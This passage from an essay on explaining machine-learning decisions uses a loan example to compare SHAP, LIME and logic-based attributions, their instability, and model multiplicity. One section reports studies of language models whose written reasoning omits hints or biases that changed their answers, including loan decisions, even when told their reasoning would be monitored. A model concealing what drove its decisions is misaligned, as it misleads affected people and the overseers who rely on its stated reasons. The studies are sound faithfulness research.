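Katakam's artificial data allow a check on individual cases. He generated 5,000 cases with 20 features from a formula that used only five or six of them, then trained a neural network on the cases. He compared each attribution with one derived from the formula, using a rank correlation in which 1 is again a perfect match.

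| Formula behind the data | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Curved, few features | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Features that act jointly | 0.47 | 0.23 |

LIME does well when the true formula is linear and badly when features act jointly, as expected of a method that fits linear models. On the joint task, LIME assigned 63% of its total attribution to features that were not in the formula, and SHAP assigned them 50%.

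These figures probably exaggerate the explainers' faults. Katakam added random errors to the outcomes, and the network still fitted its training cases perfectly, so it must have memorised some of the errors. It may well have used the irrelevant features to do so, in which case an explainer that names them is faithful to the network, even though the formula describing the data omits them. The heart-attack study avoids this problem because its known answer comes from the model itself.

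For most models, there is no known correct explanation to compare against. Metamorphic testing, a software engineering technique, instead checks relations that should hold between outputs. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) defined five such relations for explanations. They trained 85 models on each of two datasets, California house prices and wine quality, and kept those with an error within 15% of the best model's. That left 16 models for houses and 27 for wine. The table shows how often each relation failed.

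| Relation that should hold | SHAP, houses | LIME, houses | SHAP, wine | LIME, wine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the top-ranked feature moves the prediction more than changing the bottom-ranked one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| Changing a feature with almost no attribution has almost no effect | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
| The top two features' effects are in proportion to their attributions | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |
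| Two models with the same top feature react to it in the same direction | 1% | 2% | 14% | 14% |
| Two models with different top features each react more to their own | 76% | 72% | 66% | too few cases |

The explainers can usually tell the most important feature from the least important one, but the sizes of their attributions are much less reliable. More than a quarter of the features the explainers rated unimportant made a noticeable difference. A customer who reads −0.16 as twice as bad as −0.08 would often be wrong.

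Spieker and colleagues caution that a failed relation doesn't prove that the explainer is broken, and the refused applicant shows why. Ignoring signs, the exact Shapley values are 0.16 for the missed payment, 0.14 for card use and 0.10 for low income. Removing each fault alone raises the score by 0.26, 0.14 and 0.20, respectively. The top-ranked feature has a larger effect than the bottom-ranked one, so the first relation in the table holds. But the top two features' effects have a ratio of 1.9 and their attributions a ratio of 1.1, so proportionality fails even though the Shapley values are exact. The ratios differ because Shapley values average a feature's effect over many starting points, while the test changes one feature from the applicant's actual values.

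### What attributions cannot reveal

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that, in general, a correct attribution gives no information about the effect of a change. Their result depends on four premises.

- **Completeness.** The attributions add up to the difference between the person's score and the average score of the reference group.
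- **Linearity.** If a model just adds up separate functions of single features, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.
- **A rich class of models.** The model could be any member of a class flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the person with straight-line segments further away. Ordinary neural networks qualify.
- **A distant reference.** The feature varies continuously, and at least part of the reference group lies outside the range of changes the person is considering.

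SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a common method for neural networks, both satisfy the first two premises. The proof constructs two models that behave differently near the person but have the same attributions. With a single feature, completeness alone makes this possible. Suppose a score depends only on income, the applicant earns £40,000 and scores 0.50, and the reference applicant earns £60,000 and scores 0.90. Any model that gives these two scores has an income attribution of 0.50 − 0.90 = −0.40, whatever it does in between. In one such model, the score climbs steadily, so a £5,000 raise lifts it to 0.60. In another, the same raise lowers the score to 0.45, and the score climbs only at higher incomes.

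Now suppose someone uses attributions to decide whether a raise would help. Sensitivity is their chance of being right when it would, and specificity their chance of being right when it wouldn't, each for the least favourable model. Under the four premises,

$$\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}\le 1$$

A coin flip also achieves 1. So a positive attribution does not guarantee that increasing the feature raises the score, and an attribution of zero does not guarantee that the model ignores the feature.

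Few lenders would have a model in which a raise hurts the applicant, but Bilodeau and colleagues show that the problem isn't confined to this worst case. For a family of very simple curves, the sign of the attribution is wrong between a quarter and half of the time on average. They also trained ten neural networks on each of their datasets and used explanation methods to predict whether increasing a feature would raise the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than chance. Simpler local methods such as LIME could do better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to chance. The experiments used only neural networks, so they don't establish that the methods do as badly on boosted trees, which are more common in finance.

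The theorem applies only when all its premises hold. It doesn't cover linear models, which aren't rich enough, or features with only a few values, like the yes-or-no faults in the loan example. For a very small change, the slope of the model at the person's own position gives the right answer, because it doesn't depend on a distant reference group. A lender can also force the score never to fall as income rises. That rules out the dip, although a raise could still make no difference at some incomes.

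Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding which question matters and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. For the refused applicant, this took three runs, one for each fault. Other limits concern attributions across several models. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) shows, with a machine-checked proof, that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are strongly correlated.

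### The case against Shapley values, and logic instead

Since 2023 the computer scientists Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva have argued that exact Shapley values can misrepresent the prediction itself, even if nobody plans to change anything. They start from the abductive explanation, a set of features that guarantees the prediction when held at the person's values, whatever the other features are, but no longer does so if any feature is dropped from the set. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set. They require a measure of importance to be zero for every irrelevant feature and nonzero for every relevant one.

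Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example with two yes-or-no features, A and B.

| A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

The case to explain has A = 1 and B = 1. Whenever A is 1 the output is 1, so A alone guarantees the prediction and B is irrelevant. SHAP, however, compares average outputs. The average over all four rows is 0.75, and learning that A = 1 raises it to 1, a gain of 0.25. If we already know that B = 1, the average is 1.25, and learning that A = 1 lowers it to 1, a loss of 0.25. The gain and loss cancel, so A gets a Shapley value of 0, while the irrelevant B gets 0.25.

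*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) first set out how Shapley values can misrank features. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) gives a case where the feature with the largest Shapley value is irrelevant, and *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no functions with any number of variables. Létoffé and colleagues add examples with smooth, continuous outputs to show that the problem is not limited to simple tabular examples.

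The refused applicant is another example. The only abductive explanation of the refusal is low income together with the missed payment. Card use never changes a decision, yet its Shapley value is larger than that of low income. Some of this conflict arises because the Shapley values divide up the score, while relevance here concerns the decision. If we instead divide up the decision, counting a refusal as 1 and an approval as 0, low income and the missed payment get one half each and card use gets zero. The proof for yes-or-no functions shows that this repair doesn't always work.

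Defenders of Shapley values can reply that Shapley values and relevance are different measures of importance. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) argues that a feature can be decisive for a prediction and get a value of zero, while the largest value goes to a feature that can help neither guarantee the prediction nor overturn it. I find it hard to see what "importance" would mean to a customer in that case. Still, the zero for A correctly averages two opposite effects, and the mistake is to read it as "A did not matter".

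Other defenders, quoted by Létoffé and colleagues, point to SHAP's role in discoveries published in leading journals and its more than 34,000 citations by May 2025. Létoffé and colleagues respond that "rigor cannot be established by popularity", and want the main conclusions of research that relied on SHAP reassessed. That demand goes further than their proofs, which show that misleading cases exist in unlimited numbers but not how common they are among models people use. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* leaves their distribution to further research.

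The critics would keep Shapley's method but change what it divides, as Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) propose in *The Explanation Game*. In the version that Létoffé and colleagues describe, a set of features is worth 1 if fixing their values guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise. Irrelevant features then always score zero. For the applicant's refusal, the scores are again one half, one half and zero.

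Létoffé and colleagues compared the corrected scores with SHAP's on eleven datasets, using a 0-to-1 measure of overlap between the top features. The average overlap ranged from 0 on images of handwritten digits to 0.84 on a small dataset of iris flowers, and it was at most 0.43 on the three datasets with boosted trees. They describe the result as "essentially no correlation", which is too strong for the iris data but fair for most of the rest.

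Logic also yields contrastive explanations, which are minimal sets of features that could change the prediction if they took other values. The applicant has two, low income alone and the missed payment alone, which match the two counterfactuals found earlier. Every abductive explanation shares at least one feature with every contrastive one, so a complete list of either kind determines the complete list of the other. An abductive explanation holds for every possible input, while an anchor allows some exceptions.

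In an example from Koriche and colleagues, guaranteeing a loan approval takes six conditions, including citizenship, account age and length of employment, which is more than most people can keep in mind. The smallest set of conditions that guarantees a prediction is also extremely hard to compute for neural networks and random forests. Koriche and colleagues therefore limit the number of features and accept a small relevance error.

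Létoffé and colleagues keep the guarantee for complex models but check it only against a sample of cases, so it holds only for that sample. For the lender whose low-income customers had all missed a payment, a check against its files would confirm that low income alone guarantees refusal, even though the model approves low-income applicants with a clean record.

### When a language model states its own reasons

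A language model, a program that generates text, can make a decision and also write out reasons for it. Many models now produce a chain of thought, which is written reasoning that precedes the answer. This text is easy to read and requires no separate tool to explain the decision. But the same model also generates the explanation, and its fluency is not evidence that the stated reasons produced the decision.

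In the standard test, researchers ask a model a question with and without a hint that points to a certain answer. When the hint changes the answer, they check whether the model's reasoning acknowledges it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test on 12 open-weight models with 498 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 41,832 runs. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. An earlier test by Chen and colleagues found a rate of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The exact figures depend on how the text is judged, because three ways of classifying the same answers gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

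Users often see only the final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had changed a model's answer, and searched both the reasoning and the answer for mentions of the hint. In 55.4% of cases only the reasoning mentioned it, and in another 11.8% neither did. A user who saw only the answer would therefore usually not learn that a hint had changed it.

How a model receives information also affects whether its reasoning discloses using it. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models clues about a user's preferences, such as political leanings, and checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer. All 15 recorded it less often when a tool fetched the clue than when the user's message contained it. They also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference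 from raw emails or notes instead of a summary. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably make them record it more often. This is worrying for lending, where a model would presumably fetch much of its information about an applicant from files.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models from 2025 up to 2,500 invented loan applications, each in two versions that differed in one respect. They looked for factors that shifted decisions but rarely appeared among the stated reasons. Two Gemma models approved applicants with good English 3.5 and 4.8 percentage points more often. Five of the seven models favoured women, by up to 2.8 points. Claude Sonnet 4 approved members of minority religions 3.7 points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where religion had changed the decision.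 In one pair of applications with identical finances, the model described the applicant's debts as an insurmountable concern in one version and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other.

The effects are small, and because a language model wrote the paired versions, some pairs may differ in more than the intended way. Arcuschin and colleagues discarded 42% of the candidate factors for this reason. They also hid known biases in a model, and their method found 85% of them. Finding these influences required repeated runs with one fact changed, because even a more careful reading of the explanations could not have revealed them. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the same remedy for attributions.

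*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint, much as any short explanation leaves things out. It also notes that a model may mention a hint while checking its answer without having relied on it. These points give some reason to doubt a simple count of mentions as a measure of faithfulness. They are less reassuring in the loan cases, where the omitted fact reversed the decision.

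Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ask instead whether stated reasons help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases about subjects such as heart disease, income and staff turnover, with other language models as the observers. Their measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

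$$\text{gain}=\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}$$

If observers predict 70% of answers correctly without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations other, sometimes stronger, models wrote for the same answer. This suggests that a model's own explanations contain some information an outsider lacks.

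So the stated reasons help observers predict the model's answers, but most of the possible improvement is still missing. Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five observers predicted the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car run into four men and steering it into four women. It let the car go straight, and its stated reason was the principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, it steered the car into the men.

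## Whether equally good explanations agree

Two explanations of the same loan refusal can both be correct and still name different reasons. An applicant who received both would probably assume that one was wrong. Explanations vary with five things, and each needs its own measure:

| What changes | How to measure the effect |
|---|---|
| Small details of the case | Average rank correlation between the case's explanation and those of slightly altered copies |
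| The explainer's random sampling | How often repeated runs name a different leading feature or a different top three |
| The reference profile | How far each feature's attribution moves |
| The explainer | Share of the top features that two explainers have in common |
| The model, among equally accurate ones | Rank correlation between explanations of cases that the models decide alike |

The rank correlation is Spearman's, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one reverses the other.

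Stability is the degree to which an explanation stays the same under changes that should not affect it. Rerunning an explainer should not change the explanation, so any difference between runs is a defect. Changing the reference profile, the explainer or the model can change the question or the thing being explained, so a different explanation may be correct.

### Five correct answers about one applicant

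The refused applicant has a low income (L), a missed payment (M) and high card use (U). The lender's formula, 0.90 − 0.06M − 0.14U − 0.20LM, gives a correct answer to each of these questions:

| Question | L | M | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would this fault alone do to a faultless applicant's score? | 0 | −0.06 | −0.14 |
| What is each fault's Shapley share of the gap to a faultless applicant? | −0.10 | −0.16 | −0.14 |
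| What does this fault cost this applicant, given the other two? | −0.20 | −0.26 | −0.14 |
| What is each fault's share of the gap to a low-income applicant with no other fault? | 0 | −0.26 | −0.14 |
| What is each fault's share of the gap to the average of all eight profiles? | −0.075 | −0.105 | −0.070 |

Card use is the second reason when Shapley values are computed against a faultless applicant, but low income is second when faults are removed one at a time. The rank correlation between the two rankings is only 0.5.

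In *GRANITE*, Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026) explain why such answers differ. They distinguish a feature's pure effect (on its own), its full effect (with all the other features present) and its partial effect (the Shapley value). They prove that, if the reference stays the same, these differ only because of interactions. The lender's formula has one interaction, the 0.20 for low income combined with a missed payment. The pure effects leave it out, the Shapley values split it between the two features, and the full effects count it in full for both, so the full effects add up to 0.60 when the gap is only 0.40. Card use has no interactions, so all three of its effects are −0.14.

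The choice of reference profile matters just as much. If the applicant is compared with a low-income applicant who has no other fault, income is no longer a reason for the refusal, because both have a low income, and the missed payment accounts for the entire 0.20. This is a reasonable way to explain why the lender refused this applicant but approves others with the same income. It would be a poor answer for someone wondering whether a raise would help, and a lender free to choose the reference could use it to keep income out of the letter. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, a 2026 study of flood detection from radar images, similarly notes that different references can serve different scientific questions.

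Herbinger and colleagues propose dividing the cases into regions in which the methods agree. Among low-income applicants, the lender's formula becomes 0.90 − 0.26M − 0.14U, which has no interaction, so the pure, partial and full effects are the same. On a gradient-boosting model of hourly bicycle rentals, up to three successive splits of the data removed 96% of the disagreement between pure and full effects. But the lender could equally well divide its applicants by missed payments. Among those who have missed one, the formula is 0.84 − 0.20L − 0.14U, and the reasons are income and card use instead of missed payments and card use. The methods agree within either region, but the reasons depend on which region is used, so the explanation has to include a description of the region.

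### Small changes and repeated runs

Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, tested how small changes to the input affect explanations of a neural network's predictions. Each explanation combined three methods designed for neural networks. For each case, they generated 100 slightly altered copies, kept those for which the network still predicted the same class, and averaged the rank correlations between the original explanation and the copies' explanations. On data about incomes, bank marketing and home-equity credit, 28% to 30% of the explanations scored below 0.80, the study's usual threshold. On a dataset of mushrooms, 99% fell below that threshold, even though the networks made no mistakes.

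However, a small change can legitimately alter an explanation. If someone removes the refused applicant's missed payment from the record, low income no longer affects the score, so its Shapley value against a faultless applicant goes from −0.10 to 0. An explanation that still gave low income a value of −0.10 would be false.

Repeated runs of the same method can also disagree, which is harder to justify. SHAP software commonly fills in absent features from a random sample of past cases, called the background. Suppose the lender's software draws 100 past customers and all eight profiles are equally common. It then estimates the attributions in the last row of the table, where income and card use differ by only 0.005. The typical random error in that difference is about 0.011, so roughly one run in three would rank card use above income. The missed payment would almost always come first.

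Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured this effect on four datasets, one on income, one on diabetes and two on credit. They trained five types of model, from single decision trees to neural networks, and explained each prediction five times, each time with a new background of 100 cases. On Give Me Some Credit, a dataset of 45,000 borrowers, two explanations of the same prediction by the same neural network had different leading features 42.9% of the time. On the smaller German Credit and diabetes datasets, the leading feature stayed the same in 96% to 97% of runs.

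The result also depends on the measure of disagreement. Hwang and colleagues compared the disagreement between runs with the disagreement in artificially perturbed explanations. Practically no pair of runs exceeded the threshold when they measured the distance between attributions. When they measured the overlap between the top three features instead, 24% to 49% of the neural network's pairs exceeded it, depending on the dataset. In the loan example, an error of 0.01 likewise looks negligible but is enough to swap two of the three reasons. The ranking is the more relevant measure because customers and staff mostly read explanations as ranked lists.

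Explanations could be unstable even when the prediction was confident. When the researchers replaced the random background with a summary of the data by clusters, the runs agreed much better with one another, but the summary also changed the reference the explainer used. As a result, on Give Me Some Credit, 78% to 90% of the top-three lists differed from the full-background result by more than the threshold.

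Lenders that use tree-based models can avoid much of this. TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for such models, calculates its values without random sampling. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) ran TreeSHAP ten times on the same input and found no variation.

### The disagreement problem

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named conflicts between explainers "the disagreement problem". *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021) had already compared explanations that each listed six features of a transaction. LIME and SHAP shared 41.0% of their features, while LIME and TreeInterpreter, a method for tree-based models, shared only 23.5%.

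Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several explainers on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. They expected explainers to give the same top features, in the same order and with the same signs, but not the same numbers. One data scientist described two explanations of a loan denial that disagreed on whether a bankruptcy counted for or against the denial.

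Krishna and colleagues turned these expectations into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. For the refused applicant, the Shapley values against a faultless profile and the single removals share one of their top two features, so feature agreement is 0.5. Stricter measures also require the shared features to have the same position, the same sign or both. They applied the measures to six explainers on four datasets and found more disagreement on text than on tabular data. For a neural network that sorted news stories, most pairs of explainers matched on fewer than 10% of the top features when the features also had to be in the same position.

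Some of this disagreement seems to arise because the methods measure different things. On tabular data, plain gradients agreed well with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the case. Integrated Gradients agreed well with a method that multiplies each gradient by the feature's value. Methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. The first pair measures how steeply the output changes near the case, while the second estimates how much each feature contributes to the output. The output can easily change steeply with a feature that contributes little to it.

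In a separate study, 25 researchers and practitioners saw conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. In 33% of cases they preferred a method for its theory or publication date, in 32% they chose the explanation that better matched their intuition, and in 23% they said that LIME or SHAP suited tabular data. Choosing by intuition favors explanations that seem plausible, whether or not they are faithful to the model. Fourteen participants had encountered such conflicts in their own work, and only two of them used a fidelity measure to resolve them.

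### Models that decide alike for different reasons

Even with the same explainer and reference, the choice of model can change the explanation. A decision tree that splits only on missed payments and then income makes the same decisions as the lender's formula. Each explanation is faithful to its own model, but card use gets an attribution of −0.14 for the formula and zero for the tree, which does not include it.

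To measure how often this happens, Thackshanaramana trained four kinds of tree-based model and a logistic regression, a linear model for yes-or-no outcomes, on 24 datasets. Equally accurate models can also decide a case differently, so the study compared SHAP values only on cases where all five models gave the same answer. The rank correlation between two models' SHAP values was below 0.5 in 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons. It averaged 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression.

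XGBoost and a logistic regression made the same income predictions for 200 people in census data, but the main reasons in their explanations differed. These were mostly marital status, relationship and occupation for XGBoost, and education, sex and age for the logistic regression. An auditor looking for sex discrimination would notice a problem only in the logistic regression's explanations. But XGBoost may well have used sex indirectly, because the relationship feature includes the categories "husband" and "wife".

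Thackshanaramana concludes that the type of model causes the disagreement. This is plausible, because a linear model can't represent interactions however much data it has. The main experiment is weaker evidence than it appears, though. When the training data was identical, explanations from models of the same type had a correlation of 1.000, compared with 0.369 between XGBoost and logistic regression. But each same-type pair was the same program run with different random seeds. XGBoost's default settings involve no random sampling, so its two models were presumably identical. The study also used TreeSHAP for the trees and a sampling method for the logistic regression, so part of the gap may come from the explanation methods.

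Neural networks fit the theory least well. Two networks of the same type had a correlation below 0.5 in 34.4% of comparisons, close to the 40% to 49% for models of different types. The random choices in their training seem to matter a great deal. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) points out that developers introduce this randomness deliberately because it improves the models, and that they may have to control it to get reproducible explanations.

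### Agreement as evidence

Schuster and Boge (2025) argue in *How can we trust opaque systems?* that agreement between methods is a good criterion for trusting an explanation. Usually no one knows the correct explanation, so they borrow a principle from the philosophy of science: if several methods with different weaknesses give the same result, it is probably not an artefact of any one of them.

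They attach three conditions to this. The methods must have the same goal, such as explaining an individual decision. They must also give different explanations for clearly different models or cases. Some saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered, looked strikingly similar for a trained network and an untrained one, so such maps could agree perfectly and still reveal nothing about what the network had learned. Finally, each method must be robust by itself before its agreement with others counts.

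How strongly agreement between explainers suggests that they are correct depends on how independent their errors are. Suppose two explainers each name the most important feature correctly in 70% of cases and otherwise pick one of four other features at random. If their errors are independent, they agree in 51% of cases, and 96% of the answers they agree on are correct. If they always make the same errors, they agree every time but are right only 70% of the time.

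SHAP and LIME are not very independent, because they can use the same kind of regression and both run the model on unrealistic inputs. In the loan example, the Shapley values computed with a faultless applicant as the baseline exactly match the coefficients of the global surrogate. But an applicant who used either as a list of faults to fix would make the same mistake about the credit card.

Schuster and Boge accept that all methods may agree and still be wrong. Requiring each method to be robust helps only a little, because a method can make the same error consistently. They also acknowledge that their study is purely conceptual and that no one has yet established how strongly agreement correlates with correctness.

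Disagreement is weak evidence too. Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which of two conflicting attributions is correct usually makes no sense, because the methods define importance differently. Requiring the methods to have the same goal doesn't solve this if the goal is as broad as "explaining an individual decision", which all five rows of the loan table meet. If we narrow the goal until the methods use the same reference and treat interactions alike, they compute the same quantity, and agreement only confirms that the software computed it properly.

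Agreement between methods that answer different questions can still suggest that interactions are weak. The pure, partial and full effects of card use are all −0.14, and high card use does lower the model's output by 0.14 whatever the applicant's other faults. Despite this agreement, card use isn't a reason for the refusal, because it never changes the lender's decision.

Developers can also make explainers agree on purpose. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement a training objective, which lets developers set how much the explainers disagree about a model. The resulting model may be simpler to explain, but its developers can't present the agreement as independent confirmation.

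The best evidence that agreement between explanations is informative comes from comparing models. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) generated data from known formulas and trained sets of about equally accurate models on them. They then checked whether SHAP and LIME explanations matched the formulas more closely when the models' explanations agreed. For SHAP, agreement had a correlation of 0.79 with ranking the features correctly by importance, but only 0.33 with getting the direction of their effects right. For LIME, the figures were 0.70 and 0.22. Agreement is therefore a fairly good sign that an explanation has found the factors that matter in the data, but a poor sign that it has the direction of their effects right, which a refused applicant needs to know at least as much. Wang and colleagues treat low agreement as a warning, but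 they don't take high agreement as a guarantee that an explanation is correct.

### Averaging several explanations

Averaging several runs works well against the variation caused by random sampling, because every run estimates the same quantity. Five runs with 100 customers each are equivalent to one run with 500. In the loan example, averaging five runs would reduce the chance of ranking card use above income from about 32% to 15%, and averaging fifty would practically eliminate it. The main obstacle is computing time. A single run took Hwang and colleagues about 24 hours on a graphics processor for one setup with 9,000 cases. They recommend reporting how much the results vary between runs instead of presenting one run as the explanation. If two reasons keep switching places between runs, a lender could describe them as about equally important.

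Averaging different explainers is harder to justify. If we average the refused applicant's Shapley values with the effects of removing one fault at a time, we get −0.15 for income, −0.21 for the missed payment and −0.14 for card use. These numbers don't add up to the gap of 0.40, as the Shapley values do, and removing the missed payment or the low income wouldn't raise the score by the amount shown.

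Averages can also hide conflicts. If two methods give a feature the same positive attribution and a third gives it a negative one twice as large, the mean is zero, although all three attributions mark the feature as relevant. Vascotto and colleagues therefore combine rankings rather than averaging attributions, and penalise features whose signs conflict. The combined explanation still can't be more stable than the most stable method in it. They also tested whether stable explanations occurred mainly in cases on which three neural networks agreed. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the results ranged from 0.48 to 0.73 across seven datasets, so stability was at best a moderate predictor of agreement between the networks.

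Wang and colleagues found that averaging across models or repeated runs brought explanations modestly closer to the formula behind the data, but severe failures remained. A researcher studying why people default on loans might accept those failures for the modest improvement. Averaging doesn't help the refused applicant, because only one of those models was used to refuse the loan, and the average may not describe that model.

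## What a faithful explanation of an unreliable model is worth

If the lender's letter describes its model perfectly, the refused applicant knows why the model gave a score of 0.50, but that score may still be wrong.

The lender might look up loans it made before it had the model and find that 70% of applicants with a low income, a missed payment and high card use repaid. The refusal would then be wrong by the lender's own rule, which is to approve anyone whose chance of repayment is at least 65%. Yet a faithful explanation would stay the same. Its Shapley values would still add up to −0.40, although the real gap to a faultless applicant would be only 0.20 (if 90% of faultless applicants repay, as the model predicts). A higher income would still change the decision. The applicant might spend a year looking for better-paid work to get a loan that the lender should have granted at once.

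### What makes a model reliable

A model is calibrated when its predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies, and the lender's model is badly calibrated for this profile. Checking calibration takes a lot of data. With 20 past borrowers, a repayment rate of 70% has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be below 65%. With 2,000 borrowers, the standard error is about 1 point. A check on all customers together can also miss the problem, because errors for different groups can cancel. Suppose low-income applicants with no other fault are as common as applicants with this profile, and they score 0.90 but repay only 70% of the time. The two errors then cancel exactly in the overall average.

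Accuracy is the share of decisions that turn out right, and good calibration doesn't guarantee it. If all eight of the lender's scores were exactly right and the profiles were equally common, its decisions would still match the outcome for only 71.5% of applicants. One reason is that the lender refuses a group in which 64% would repay.

A poor model can also have a respectable accuracy figure. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) studies RisCanvi, a tool that has supported decisions about parole and prison conditions in Catalonia since 2009. For people released in 2019, its predictions about who would return to prison were right 71.5% of the time. But only 29% did return, so predicting that nobody would return would have been right 71% of the time. RisCanvi missed 84% of those who returned. Because it is a logistic regression,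 anyone with its coefficients could explain every score faithfully, including the scores of the people it missed.

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) lists two conditions for test results to carry over to new cases: the test set must be large enough, and the new cases must come from the same population. In the Catalan study, the gradient-boosting program CatBoost correctly predicted the outcome for 78.5% of its training cases but only 63.6% of the 2019 releases. Some of that drop is normal, since models do better on their own training data, but the population had also changed. About 55% of the training cases were people who had returned to prison, partly because the researchers could not yet confirm who had stayed out in the most recent years. Among people who did not return, the share CatBoost wrongly flagged rose from 26% to 47%.

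Even a reliable model gets a case wrong if the record is wrong, as when the missed payment belongs to a namesake.

Finally, equally accurate models can decide the same case differently, which is called predictive multiplicity. Researchers call a collection of such models a Rashomon set, after a 1950 film in which several people give credible but incompatible accounts of a crime. Two models that are each right 90% of the time can disagree about up to 20% of people if they make mistakes about different people. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) points out that some people's outcomes then depend only on a random seed, the arbitrary number that starts a training run.

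In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) measure this for each person with a conflict ratio, the share of models that make the minority prediction. If 30 of 100 equally good models would approve the refused applicant, the ratio is 0.30. On COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending in the United States, they computed every sufficiently accurate small decision tree, more than 2 million in all. For 52% of people, the trees did not all make the same prediction. This is a strict test of agreement, since one differing tree among more than 2 million is enough to fail it.

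Singh and Castillo found much less conflict among 78 simple scoring models of nearly equal accuracy. Two models picked at random agreed on 91% of predictions, whereas the average for 78 models that are each wrong a third of the time could be as low as 55%. All 78 agreed about nearly 70% of people, and most of the disagreement concerned people close to the threshold. They suggest that their extra requirements may have helped, since every model had to have similar error rates across groups and had to lower the risk score for progress in rehabilitation. The models' coefficients still varied widely, so a person on whom all 78 agreed could have received quite different explanations depending on the model used.

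### How the two kinds of error combine

An explainer that uses a surrogate adds its own errors. For yes-or-no outcomes, we can work out how these combine with the model's errors. For example, a prediction model might be right in 90% of cases, and its surrogate might match the model's answer in 87.5%.

The surrogate is right when it agrees with the model and the model is right. It is also right when it disagrees with the model and the model is wrong, because with only two possible answers, disagreeing with a wrong one means giving the right one. Let d be the share of cases in which the model is wrong and the surrogate disagrees with it. The surrogate repeats the model's mistake in the remaining 0.10 − d. Subtracting these repeated mistakes from the cases of agreement, and adding the cases in which the surrogate corrects the model, gives

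$$\text{share right}=0.875-(0.10-d)+d=0.775+2d$$

Since d can be anything from 0 to 0.10, the surrogate is right in between 77.5% and 97.5% of cases. For a model with accuracy a and a surrogate that agrees with it in a share f of cases, the general bounds are

$$|a+f-1|\;\le\;\text{share right}\;\le\;1-|a-f|$$

If the surrogate's disagreements had nothing to do with the model's mistakes, it would be right in 80% of cases.

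A surrogate at the top of the range predicts outcomes better than the model does, but only because it departs from the model every time the model is wrong. It is a bad explanation of the model because it hides all of the model's mistakes. Comparing a surrogate with real outcomes therefore does not test its faithfulness. An applicant wants a right decision and an explanation that matches it, and gets both in 0.775 + d of cases, which is between 77.5% and 87.5%.

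### Recourse, contesting and wrong decisions

A refused applicant can respond in two ways. Recourse means changing one's circumstances so that the model decides differently next time, and it takes the refusal as valid. Contesting means arguing that the refusal was a mistake and that the lender should reverse it. Computer scientists have written a great deal about recourse and much less about contesting. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, think this is because no one had clearly defined what makes a decision contestable. They distinguish three decisions:

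- The **normatively correct** decision depends on the fact the lender cares about. It is to approve the applicant if they would actually repay.
- The **epistemically correct** decision depends on the best possible estimate. It is to approve the applicant if the true probability of repayment, given their true features, exceeds the lender's threshold.
- The **actual** decision depends on the model's estimate, given the features on record.

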